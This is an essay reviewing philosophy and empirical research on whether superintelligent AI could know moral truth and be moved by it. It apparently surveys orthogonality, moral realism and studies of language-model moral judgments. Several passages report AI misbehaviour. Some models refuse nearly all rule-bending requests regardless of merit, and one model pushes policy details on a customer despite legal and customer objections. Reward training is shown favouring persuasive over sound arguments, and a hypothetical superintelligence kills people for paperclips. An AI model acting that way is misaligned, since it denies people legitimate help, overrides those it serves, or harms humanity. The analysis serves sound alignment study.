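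## What a superintelligence could add to moral knowledge, and whether it would act on it

If people can't work out how much a pig's pain matters, or which of Arrhenius's principles to give up, a more intelligent reasoner might be able to tell them. That depends on what is stopping people from working it out.

### Five sources of moral error

Moral mistakes have at least five sources, and intelligence is a better cure for some than for others.

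| Source | Example | Would more intelligence help? |
|---|---|---|
| False factual beliefs | Surgeons operate on newborn babies with little pain relief because they think newborns hardly feel pain | Yes, given enough evidence |
| Faulty inference | A jury convicts an innocent man because it misunderstands a statistic | Yes |
| Bias | A judge is more lenient with people who remind him of his son | Often, though training could add new biases |
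| Missing concepts or experience | A woman can't explain what is wrong with how her boss treats her, because nobody has a name for it | Probably with concepts, perhaps not with experience |
| Mistaken starting points | A consistent Caligula thinks other people's suffering is good | Unclear |

Until the 1980s, many surgeons operated on newborns with little or no pain relief. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues reported that premature babies who received a strong painkiller during heart surgery had much weaker stress reactions and fewer complications. A cleverer surgeon might have suspected this sooner, but somebody still had to measure the babies' hormones to check. A superintelligence would also need evidence to find out what pigs feel, though it might design better experiments than people have.

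Arithmetic alone can correct the jury's mistake. Suppose the DNA at a crime scene matches one person in a million, and a man who lives in a city of ten million matches it. The prosecutor says the odds against the man's innocence are a million to one. But about ten people in the city would match, so without other evidence, the chance that he is guilty is only about one in ten.

A superintelligence could look for bias by asking itself the same question in a thousand wordings and checking whether its answers changed. This would reveal framing effects, but not a bias that affected every wording equally.

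New concepts can help people see a wrong they had overlooked. Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept groping her, and when she applied for unemployment benefits she struggled to say why she had quit. In 1975 a group of women who took up her case settled on the name "sexual harassment". A superintelligence might come up with many such concepts, but experience is harder to supply. Someone who has never been depressed may think a depressed friend is lazy, and reading about depression may not completely change his mind.

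Most of the dispute about superintelligence and ethics is about starting points. Two superintelligences could know everything about pigs, never reason badly, and still disagree about whether eating them is wrong. One might start from the premise that suffering matters equally whoever feels it, and the other from the premise that we have duties only to beings who can make agreements with us, which pigs can't. Making both more intelligent won't settle that disagreement.

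A superintelligence could probably have done a lot of good in 1800, because the excuses that the planter's son made for slavery were mostly false. It is less clear what it could do for population ethics, because everyone who compares worlds A and Z already knows how many people live in each and how well their lives go.

If moral realism is true, at least one of the two superintelligences is wrong about pigs, but it may not be able to discover its mistake. If Richard Boyd's naturalism is correct, a superintelligence could study goodness the way scientists study nutrition. If moral facts have no effects on anything, further observation won't reveal them, and greater intelligence would help only if it came with better intuitions.

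On a stance-dependent view like Street's, two superintelligences with different starting values could disagree without either being wrong, because a starting point can be mistaken only in light of the reasoner's other values. To answer a moral question for human beings, a superintelligence would have to work out what they would accept after reflection. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this would make the question easier to answer, since people can check predictions about what someone would care about in other circumstances. But the superintelligence would be learning what human values imply, and its own values might imply something else. And if Richard Ngo is right that people's conclusions depend on the order in which they hear arguments, it would find several answers.

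If error theory is true, there are no moral facts to find. One reader of Bentham's Bulldog predicted that a superintelligence will say so, and that philosophers will refuse to believe it.

### The case for optimism

Bentham's Bulldog bases his estimate of about 60% partly on what people have already learned. People know that the universe is billions of years old, even though no observation can prove that it didn't begin five minutes ago with fossils and false memories already in place. He thinks philosophers have learned harder things too, such as that a world is not better just because its average wellbeing is higher. People got their philosophical ability as a by-product of natural selection, but developers could aim for it directly, so he expects AI systems to end up with more of it.

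He also notes that philosophy needs few experiments, so a mind that thinks quickly could make progress quickly. A world with superintelligence would also have an enormous amount of intellectual labour available for inventing new methods.

The comparison with what people know works better for the age of the universe than for ethics. Hardly anyone believes the universe began five minutes ago, but people disagree about many moral questions however long they think about them. Bentham's Bulldog also claims to know the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, a probability puzzle that still divides philosophers. If people on both sides feel they know the answer, that feeling is poor evidence that anyone does.

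He thinks the most promising plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman:

1. Train several superintelligences to reason in different ways. One might trust intuitions about particular cases, for example, while another prefers simple theories.
2. Test them on questions with answers that people can check, in mathematics, physics and forecasting.
3. Put moral questions to the systems that did best.

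The tests would show a lot about each system's inferences and biases but little about its moral starting points. The two superintelligences that disagree about pigs might forecast next year's harvest equally well. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that ethics may require the right intuitions, but he hopes that training a superintelligence will also give it accurate ones, since it should be free of the usual human biases. Removing those biases, however, wouldn't settle which of the two systems is right about pigs.

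Another of his plans relies on people often being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on how well they reason, and the best systems would grade the next generation. Graders would try not to mark a system down just because they disagreed with its conclusions. That is sensible, but he admits that a brilliant Kantian and a brilliant utilitarian could then get the same grade.

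An AI could be useful without solving ethics. Bentham's Bulldog thinks we should expect, at minimum, a system somewhat better than the best human philosophers. Such a system would probably still miss a great deal, but it could point out bad arguments and notice when a slaveholder's excuse depended on a false belief.

*Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) lists human limits that a superintelligence might not share. People can't work through the consequences of many ethical theories at once, and they reflect on their values only now and then. They cling to a moral outlook once they have adopted it, and often fail to do what they think is right. A superintelligence could keep a complete record of its moral decisions and search it for inconsistencies. It might also discover moral concepts that nobody has thought of and that are as important as rights or duties, and work out an ethics that takes proper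 account of non-human minds.

Lu defines a superintelligence as a system that outperforms every human at a wide range of cognitive tasks, and counts moral reasoning as one of them. A superintelligence would therefore be better than any human at moral reasoning by definition, but this doesn't settle whether a system that outperformed everyone at science and engineering would also be better at ethics. A system could search its past decisions for conflicts, but if it had been consistently wrong, it would find nothing to correct.

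Lu compares a future moral AI with AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Later versions learned by playing against themselves, and professionals now study moves that the programs discovered. But a Go program can measure a strategy by how often it wins, and nobody knows of a comparable measure in ethics.

Lu also expects a superintelligence's ethics to differ from ours, perhaps so much that we couldn't understand them. Relativists could say the superintelligence belongs to another moral culture, but this wouldn't help us decide what to do if it wanted to abolish private property. Realists have more reason to defer to it, since it seems more likely than we are to find the moral facts. But a badly designed system might also reach conclusions that nobody could understand.

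### Whether moral knowledge needs feeling

*What might superintelligences value?*, a 2015 Oxford University Press blog post, argues that a superintelligence could reliably benefit us only if it understood "from the inside" what it is like to have pleasant or distressing experiences. A machine that had never been in pain might know which nerves fire when a child burns her hand and still not see why her pain matters.

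*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) traces values to living things' need to keep themselves alive. An animal that can taste the bitterness of a poisonous berry spits it out, instead of eating it and being eliminated by natural selection. Heylighen concludes that language models can't suffer because they have no body to keep alive. But he thinks they can still be of some use in ethics because they absorb human values from the text they learn from.

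Other philosophers put more weight on a shared way of life. John McDowell argued that someone who didn't share a community's concerns might not be able to tell how its moral words apply to new cases. Friends may make a man laugh by teasing him about his baldness, but the same joke would be cruel if he had just started chemotherapy. It would be hard to write a rule that separated all the cruel jokes from the friendly ones, but people can usually tell the difference because they know what it is like to be laughed at.

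The philosopher Peter Railton doubts that a machine would need the feelings themselves. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he points out that a system could translate "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" as "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" rather than "of previous years" without feeling nostalgia. He thinks a machine might similarly learn to model what people feel and give weight to their goals. In a podcast lecture (University of Oxford, 2022), he suggests it might be enough for a system to be sensitive to the morally relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately.

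John Rawls thought that moral persons have two powers: a sense of justice and the ability to form a view of what makes life worth living. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that a system without feelings could in principle have both. One objection is that a sense of justice includes a desire to act justly, and nothing without feelings can desire anything. But on some theories, to desire something is mainly to be disposed to bring it about, and a machine could have that disposition.

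McDowell's argument is therefore not decisive. A system that had read millions of descriptions of jokes and how people reacted to them might become very good at telling which were cruel, though only tests can show how good any particular system is. It is harder to say whether such a system would know that pain is bad or only that people say so. A woman colour-blind from birth can learn which tomatoes are red by asking her friends. Her beliefs may be perfectly reliable, but they depend on her friends' eyesight.

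This dependence matters most where a superintelligence is supposed to improve on us. People can tell it that burns hurt, but not what, if anything, an octopus feels when a fisherman cuts off one of its arms. Lu expects a superintelligence to simulate the senses of other animals, but a simulation might predict exactly what the octopus will do next without showing whether it is suffering. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that if moral insight requires consciousness, we should build conscious AIs to do the moral thinking. That might work, but we would first have to know how to build them, and they could suffer.

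### Whether there is one "good" to discover

In *Dialogue*, a written debate from 2026, the AI safety researcher Davidad claims that the best language models no longer just copy human values and have begun to grasp what it means to be good. He thinks goodness is a "natural abstraction", a concept that very different minds would arrive at because it fits the way things are. For example, aliens who needed to work out areas and volumes would presumably discover integration. If goodness is also a natural abstraction, a mind that gets better at finding coherent explanations should get closer to understanding it, even if its first ideas about goodness came from confused people.

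His opponent in the debate doubts that anyone, human or machine, has found such a concept. He observes that our moral ideas work fairly well close to ordinary life and break down elsewhere, and that models give contradictory answers when the prompt changes. He also thinks a model can learn what people believe about goodness more easily than what goodness is. If morality were like integration, he says, we would expect whole classes of moral problems to have agreed solutions.

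Davidad replies that people could calculate the area of a circle long before anyone had a general theory of integration. That is a fair reply, since ethics may be at an early stage, but it doesn't give us a reason to think there is a general theory to find. When his opponent asks why he believes in one, Davidad says he believed in it long before language models existed, lost some confidence around 2016, and regained it in the past year by talking to the models. He admits that this will make some people suspicious.

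They discuss what would count as evidence. The opponent would be impressed if problems like abortion and prison were solved and the solutions became common knowledge. Davidad predicts that much of the confusion about the classic moral dilemmas will have cleared up by 2032. Even if that happens, people might agree because they all talked to similar models. Agreement between a language model and a system that had learned nothing from human writing would be much better evidence, because the two would be less likely to make the same mistakes.

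If Ross was right that there are several basic duties rather than a single good, a superintelligence could still learn all of them. But greater intelligence would then be less likely to lead different minds to the same answer, and a system that started with only some of the duties might never notice the others.

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

A superintelligence could know more about ethics than any human and still not act on it. Similarly, a con man may understand his victims' feelings better than their friends do and use what he knows to rob them.

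The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis says that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might explain why killing is wrong better than anyone ever has, and still kill people to make more paperclips.

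The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a superintelligence could think about its goals as well as how to achieve them, so one with the goal of making paperclips would surely notice that paperclips aren't worth killing people for. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that it would need some standard for deciding which goal is better. Since its goal is to make paperclips, it would choose the goal that leads to the most paperclips, which is nearly always the one it already has.

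Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, captures the paperclip maker and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds. It offers to build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the paperclip maker agrees to care about ecosystems instead. The paperclip maker changes its goal at once, because doing so yields the most paperclips.

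People do change their goals after thinking about them, though. Dung suggests in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that our real final goals might be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This is not very convincing, since people have starved themselves to death for causes. His better reply is that AI systems and people are very different, so what is true of human goals may not be true of an AI's.

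### Whether learning would make an AI moral

Railton has a different reason to expect intelligence and morality to go together. Two-year-old children are about as good as chimpanzees of the same age at solving problems alone, but they also join in tasks with other people and share the rewards without being told to, which even adult chimpanzees don't do. Railton thinks this willingness to cooperate explains much of what is special about human intelligence, because it lets people share languages and build on what others have learned. Three- and four-year-olds also resist a rule from an adult if they think it is harmful or unfair, so they seem to work out some of their ethics for themselves.

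If moral learning and other learning depend on the same abilities, engineers might not be able to leave out either without damaging the other. Railton finds some support for this in psychopaths, who tend to have trouble paying attention, controlling their impulses and foreseeing what will turn out badly for them.

Dung replies that Railton's evidence is about moral abilities, while the orthogonality thesis is about goals. But some of that evidence is also about goals, because a toddler who helps a stranger has a motive as well as a skill. A more serious difficulty, which Railton himself raises, is that some intelligent, manipulative people do well for a long time by taking advantage of others. He answers that such people can exploit a community that shares knowledge but couldn't build one. An AI doesn't need to build one, however, because its developers can train it on what human communities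 have already written down.

The philosopher Steve Petersen argues that an AI would tend towards ethics if its goals were complicated enough. The argument of Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, goes roughly like this:

1. Programmers can't spell out a complicated goal in advance. Even "make paperclips" leaves it open whether staples count, or whether something is still a paperclip if there is nobody left to use it.
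2. So the AI has to learn what its final goal is.
3. It can't do this by checking the goal against a deeper goal, because the deeper goal would then be the final one. It has to look for the version of the goal that fits best with everything else it believes and aims at.
4. An agent whose aims fit together has to cooperate with its future selves.
5. An AI can copy and rewrite itself, so it will see no sharp line between its future selves and its descendants, or between its own goals and those of the people who designed it.
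6. It will therefore try to fit its goals together with everyone else's, which is very close to reasoning ethically.

Petersen supports the fourth step with Hortense, a character Street based on an example of Derek Parfit's. Hortense doesn't care at all about pain she will feel on a future Tuesday, so she books a painful operation for next Tuesday without an anaesthetic, to save money. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and try to cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. She seems to be in conflict with herself, and a superintelligence presumably wouldn't be.

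The fifth step is the weakest. An AI may recognize that its designers made it for a purpose without adopting that purpose. A boy whose father raises him to be a thief can understand exactly what his father wants and still become a priest. Hortense has to deal with her Tuesday self because they share a body and a bank account, but a powerful enough AI might not need to deal with its designers.

Petersen gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical. He accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula seems possible, so he needs the further claims about copies and designers. He also accepts that his argument might not apply to a simple goal. If engineers could specify the exact alloy and shape of a paperclip, an AI could start making paperclips without first learning what its goal was.

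### Whether moral truth would move it

If there are objective moral truths, perhaps anyone who knew them would have to act on them. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true, an AI that was a genuine moral agent would adopt objective values even if its designers wanted something else. Häggström points out that realism alone isn't enough for this. Three things would have to be true:

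- **Realism:** there are objective moral truths.
- **Cognitivism:** any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them. (Most philosophers use the word for the weaker view that moral claims can be true or false.)
- **Internalism:** any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it. He admits that if it were true, his argument about the paperclip maker would fail, because that argument assumes an agent can keep a goal like making paperclips no matter how much it learns.

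The argument depends on both moral realism and internalism, here the view that moral judgement always brings some motivation. Dung notes that 65% of the metaethics specialists in the PhilPapers survey leaned towards realism and 41% towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both, but Dung thinks the real figure is lower because realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Survey results can't settle whether the views are true, but the combination is not the standard view among specialists.

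The survey's sense of internalism is also weaker than Häggström's. Someone who is slightly reluctant to kill has some motivation not to, but may still do it. Many internalists add that moral judgement motivates only people who are rational or psychologically normal, and a superintelligence might not be normal.

Dung's main objection would apply even if moral judgement always motivated everyone. A professor of moral philosophy could give excellent advice and feel no inclination to follow any of it. Internalists don't deny this, but they say that when she calls an act wrong, she isn't making a genuine moral judgement, perhaps because she only means that other people call it wrong. A superintelligence could likewise say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone. Internalists would conclude that it never really judged killing to be wrong, but it would be just as dangerous.

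Dung concludes that the arguments fail to show that a superintelligence must be moral. He thinks that refuting the orthogonality thesis would require showing that an AI can't acquire certain abilities unless it has certain goals. Experience with reinforcement learning gives some reason to doubt that abilities depend on goals in this way. In this training, developers reward a system for some results and not others, and they can reward almost anything. Programs rewarded for earning points in a video game sometimes become very good at a useless task, going round in circles collecting points forever without finishing the game.

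A superintelligence would need much broader abilities than a video-game program, and Dung leaves open whether developers could produce those abilities no matter what they rewarded. Heylighen thinks the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they learn human values together with human knowledge. He also thinks that a mind without values couldn't decide which of countless possibilities were worth considering. He may be right that a general intelligence needs some sense of what is relevant. But a con man can have an excellent sense of what is relevant and still have bad goals, and after a language model's initial training, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning, which could give it other goals.

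Even a superintelligence that acted on objective moral truth might not be good for us. Häggström considers a possibility Bostrom raised, that the true morality is to maximize pleasure. Human brains are probably not the most efficient way to do this, so a perfectly moral superintelligence might replace us with something that produced pleasure more efficiently. Oxford University Press's post describes a similar worry, that machines designed to be friendly might learn something about the universe that convinced them human beings don't matter.

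Bostrom suggested a compromise in which a superintelligence would use nearly all of the reachable universe to produce pleasure and leave the Milky Way to humans. But if Häggström's tall order were true, the superintelligence would do whatever morality required, so people couldn't impose this compromise.

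## How well AI systems judge moral questions, and who could check

Nobody has a superintelligence to test, but researchers have asked existing language models many moral questions. Some measured whether people like a model's advice, some whether it matches what most people think, and some whether the model gives the same advice twice. It is much harder to measure whether the advice is right.

### A language model and the Ethicist

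The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral dilemmas in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. Danica Dillion and colleagues asked 900 people to compare his advice on 50 dilemmas with advice from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* that participants rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

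Dillion and colleagues call this "perceived moral expertise" in the version they published in 2025. In an earlier draft, which Scientific American quotes, they claimed that models had "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The published wording is better, because the raters could not check which advice was correct.

GPT-4o's training data may also have included some of Appiah's columns. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4 came out. The researchers gave the model one of Appiah's replies so that it would imitate his style. The raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and 17 academics and clergy with experience in ethics.

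Some participants rated single pieces of advice without knowing who had written them, and found the two sources about equally useful. Others saw both answers to a dilemma and chose the model's 57% of the time. Experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them compared the answers this way, so their preference may be due to chance.

This is fairly good evidence that GPT-4's advice contained few blunders obvious to an expert. But people can find advice useful even when it is wrong. In a second experiment with 642 people, 46.3% preferred Appiah's advice when they didn't know the source, and 53.2% did when they knew. The advice was the same, so knowing the source seems to have influenced some of them.

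Writing style can also influence the ratings. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues found that 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral reasoning above that of university students. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply, attributes the higher ratings to how the model writes.

### Agreement and bias

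Another approach is to compare a model's verdicts with those of ordinary people. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o and an older model predicted how 940 people would rate 60 situations. The predictions correlated strongly with people's average ratings but were clearly off in 52 of the 60 cases. Predictions can correlate strongly and still be wrong, just as a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high correlates perfectly with the temperature.

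Agreement with most people is also a poor test of moral judgement. A model that always agreed with slaveholders in 1800 would have been wrong about slavery.

In a series of experiments published in 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder looked for biases in AI models' moral advice. In the first, described in PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) answered 13 moral dilemmas and 9 questions about cooperation. The people showed some omission bias, a tendency to prefer doing nothing even when acting would have better results, and the models showed more.

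Some philosophers would not call this a bias, because they think causing harm is worse than allowing it. The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, which people did not do. This is harder to defend. If a model answers "no" when someone asks whether she should report a colleague, and "no" again when she asks whether she should keep quiet, at least one answer is wrong.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' judgements could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier claims about models' moral preferences do not hold up, because those claims depended on one way of presenting the options. Most of the models they tested are now old, so current models may have different biases.

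### Reasoning well without right answers

The philosopher Seth Lazar is more impressed by current models. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an essay for the Cosmos Institute, he says they are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. His evidence is mostly about their ability to recognise and understand reasons, which he distinguishes from the disposition to act on them.

In an early test with only twelve cases, judges who didn't know whether a person or a model had written each moral analysis rated the models' analyses at least as highly as the people's. The models seemed to do worse when the researchers added irrelevant detail. In a later test with 1,000 cases, models picked out largely the same morally relevant features with or without the irrelevant detail.

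Another group built a test called MoReBench, for which philosophers wrote criteria for a good analysis of each case. The best models met about 60–70% of these criteria by weight. Lazar objects that nobody can interpret this score without a human score to compare it with. When his team asked models to write the criteria instead of philosophers, the models' score rose as high as 89%. He thinks the models' criteria were also clearer. But clear criteria can still leave out something that matters, and if models all tend to miss the same thing, using one to check another's work won't reveal the omission.

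Lazar thinks people in a liberal democracy can reasonably disagree about deep moral questions, so he asks whether a model's answer is well reasoned and within a socially acceptable range. He doesn't claim to measure whether the answer is correct. This is a sensible way to test a chatbot that has to serve people with different views. The test would be less useful for finding out whether society is wrong, because in Charleston in 1800 the socially acceptable range included slavery and barely included abolition.

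His team also found weaknesses when they asked models for help getting round unjust or absurd rules in cases where helping would hurt nobody. OpenAI's models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved respect. A model that never helps anyone break a rule would have refused to help a runaway slave. Claude and Gemini were better at telling which rules deserved respect, while Grok agreed to most requests, including many it should have refused.

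In another test of coherence, the researchers wrote sets of seven statements that described the same thing with rising stakes, such as more and more lives saved. They asked models to choose between each statement and various unrelated ones. A coherent model should choose a statement at least as often when its stakes go up. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, and a model that hadn't been trained to act as an assistant scored 10%.

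### When rewording changes the decision

Models look worse in tests of what they do. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) put nine models in charge of three simulated decisions. In the first, an agent monitoring an industrial plant detects a chemical leak and must either intervene or obey an instruction to wait for legal review. In the second, the agent can recommend an expensive upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it can answer a customer's question about a financial company's data policy or just send her a link.

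They worded each scenario in five ways without changing any morally relevant fact, and raised the stakes in five steps. The leak, for instance, ranged from a contained breach to one that would poison a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. Some further runs added facts that made everyone involved agree on one option. They then gave each model four scores:

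- **Stability (S):** 1 if rewording makes no difference to how often the model acts, and lower the more difference it makes.
- **Monotonicity (M):** the net change in how often the model acts as the stakes rise, divided by the total movement up and down. If it acts in 20%, 80%, 20%, 80% and 100% of runs, M is 80/200 = 0.4. A model that never changes its decision gets 1.
- **Decisiveness (D):** 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), averaged over the five levels, where *p* is the share of runs in which the model acts. If *p* is always 0.5, the decision is a coin toss and D is 0.
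- **Pareto viability (P):** 2*c* − 1, where *c* is how often the model chooses the option that everyone prefers.

(M and S also include small corrections for chance.) The overall score is

C = (S × M × D × P)^(1/4),

with P counted as 0 if it is negative. A zero on any of the four therefore makes the overall score zero. These are the results for five of the nine models:

| Model | Chemical leak | Data policy | Upgrade | Largest shift from rewording |
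|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 88 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 99 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 73 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 77 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 97 points |

A shift of 99 points means Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always acted under one wording and almost never under another, though the facts and stakes were the same. For eight of the nine models, rewording caused a shift of more than 50 points in at least one scenario. A good score in one scenario didn't predict a good score in another.

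Models could hold firmly to a value and still fail. Claude Sonnet was so committed to openness about the data policy that it insisted on giving details even after the legal team had said the internal documents contained errors and the customer had said she would rather read the policy online.

These results are compatible with Lazar's. A model may list the right considerations whenever someone asks for an analysis and still decide differently when it has to act, just as people can know why they should exercise and not do it.

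Libert and colleagues conclude that agents built on language models are not yet the kind of thing that can be aligned with anybody's values. That conclusion seems too strong. They used three scenarios, each with a single forced choice, and several developers have released stronger models since. They also didn't test people, who can be inconsistent too. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, a change of wording shifted the share of people who chose the safe programme by 50 percentage points. But Libert and colleagues' results are a good reason not to trust a test with only one version of each question.

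Three of the four scores measure consistency, and the fourth measures correctness only where everyone agrees on the answer. A system that decides whether to return escaped slaves could get a perfect score of 1 if it sent them back unless their owners agreed to let them go, however cruel the owners were and however anyone worded the cases. Libert and colleagues accept this kind of limit, since they offer their conditions as a minimum for any system, not a complete standard.

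### The calibration problem

To measure correctness in hard cases, we would need to know the answers. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain, and anyone can check this by recording whether it rained. If a moral adviser says there is a 70% chance that eating pigs is wrong, we can check that only against other moral judgements. Sarah McGrath has pressed this point about human moral experts.

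The obvious solution is to use experts' judgements, but experts can disagree. An early program called MedEthEx learned from a medical ethicist, who rated how strongly each possible response to a patient satisfied or violated four duties and then said which response was right. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that the program could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, so at best it could predict what one particular ethicist would say. *Limitations of Computational Morality* adds that proposals for artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise exists, which is disputed.

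The problem also makes it hard to tell whether a new model is better than an old one. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. A utilitarian might see this as progress and a follower of Kant might see it as decline, and the change doesn't show who is right.

We could test an AI system on the moral claims people know best, such as that slavery and torture for fun are wrong, before asking it harder questions, such as how we should treat pigs. Scientists can similarly check a thermometer in melting ice and boiling water, then trust it in between. A system that failed would not deserve our trust. But passing is weak evidence, because a language model was trained on thousands of condemnations of slavery and may just repeat them. Rival moral theories also give the same answer in most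 of the easy cases, so we can't use the test to decide which theory to follow where they differ.

### What mathematicians can check

Mathematicians can check an AI's work without already knowing the answer. Language models can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Nobody has to trust the model or follow its ideas to know whether the proof is valid, though a mathematician still has to check that the Lean statement is the one she meant to prove.

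Lean can also check whether the conclusion of a moral argument follows from its premises, if the argument is written in Lean. Suppose the premises are that causing severe pain for a small benefit is wrong, and that a certain farm causes pigs severe pain for a small benefit. Lean can confirm that if both premises are true, what the farm does is wrong. A veterinarian can help assess the second premise, but no program can check the first. An argument for slavery would pass the same check if its conclusion followed from its premises, even if those premises were false.

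Mathematicians also have to accept axioms they can't prove, but they mostly agree on which to use, and a proof from those axioms is usually what they wanted. People who disagree about pigs, however, often disagree about the first premise.

### Checking the facts and the past

Some moral advice from an AI system rests on predictions that people can check. A doctor might ask a system whether to tell a dying man how little time he has left. If it recommends telling him because he would want to know and would cope well with the news, the doctor can find out whether such predictions usually come true. She could also test which facts the advice depends on, for example by asking what the system would recommend if the man would rather not know. But the system's accuracy about patients would not show whether it gives their wishes the right weight.

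Another test would be to give a system only the knowledge people had in 1700 and see whether it worked out that slavery was wrong. If it did, it would have found a mistake that most people at the time missed, without copying the answer from us, and we would have some reason to listen when it objected to something we do now.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, took a step in this direction. They collected text from 1221 to 2022 and used it to train two language models for each of nine centuries, as stand-ins for the people of the time. They then summarised each model's values as 19 numbers, based on its answers to 5,104 questions, and set three tasks for methods of training AI systems:

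1. Keep up with people's values as they change from century to century.
2. Predict the values of later centuries from those of earlier ones.
3. Interact with the simulated people, influencing them and learning from them, without holding back their moral progress.

A method scores well on the second task if the system it trains has values close to those of later centuries. Extending the most recent change in a straight line usually did worse than keeping up with current values, but a more complicated projection sometimes did better. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory.

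The scores measure how well a system predicts change, which is different from recognising an error. Virginia's leaders in the 1780s called slavery an evil, but many of their grandchildren defended it. If a system that learned from those leaders had predicted this shift, the measure would have counted its prediction as progress. Qiu and colleagues say they avoided assuming in advance which direction progress takes, but rewarding closeness to later values amounts to assuming that later values are better.

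The test also has practical problems. Nearly all the text is in English, and the models reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent. They had also been trained on modern text, including text about the abolition of slavery, before their further training on old books. For a cleaner test, researchers would have to train a system from scratch on text from before the change it is meant to predict. For the earliest centuries, there may not be enough text to train a capable one.

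### Asking people whether they have become wiser

We could also ask people whether a change in their values was an improvement. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, built a method on this idea and tried it with 500 Americans. It works roughly like this:

1. A chatbot asks each participant how an AI should answer a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It keeps asking what they would pay attention to until it can write down a value, for example helping her make her own choice.
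2. GPT-4 writes stories about imaginary people who move from one participant's value to another's.
3. Other participants say whether the person in the story has become wiser.
4. If most agree, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second. The arrows together form a "moral graph".

The graph had 85 values, and its arrows formed only one small loop, so people's judgements of wisdom were surprisingly consistent with one another. The value most often proposed by women who had considered an abortion ranked near the top, though nobody had told the system to treat these women as experts. When participants saw where their own value ranked, 89% thought its position was fair.

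Klingefjord and colleagues take this to show that people endorsed values that others had judged wiser than their own. But someone whose value lost can think the vote was fair without thinking the winning value was right. The researchers hope that a superintelligence could one day add its own values to the graph and that people could check each step. That would be better than taking its word, provided people can tell actual improvements from changes that only sound persuasive.

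The participants may not have been able to judge whether a change in someone's values was a gain in wisdom. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like one, and Klingefjord and colleagues accept that a convincing story might sway people. Researchers could test this by showing people an equally convincing story about someone changing in the opposite direction. If people approved of that change too, their approval would be evidence that the writing was persuasive, not that the change was wise.

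Even a lasting change of mind does not prove that the new view is right. A southerner who grew up with Jefferson's doubts about slavery and later came to share Calhoun's enthusiasm for it would probably have said that he had become wiser. His approval of his new view would count for more if he had heard from slaves as well as from Calhoun.

The moral graph has since become part of a larger project. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Klingefjord, Lowe and many colleagues argue for applying richer descriptions of people's values to institutions as well as AI systems. That might produce better institutions, but people would still need a way to tell whether those values were right.

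### When approval rewards persuasion

Developers commonly train language models on human approval. People compare two answers to the same question, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which they will choose. It gives each answer a score *r*, so that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Suppose A is a persuasive moral argument with a bad premise, B is a sound but clumsy one, and people choose A 60% of the time. The reward model will learn to score A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If enough comparisons are like this one, training will favour persuasive arguments over sound ones, even if nobody intends this and the language model isn't trying to deceive anyone.

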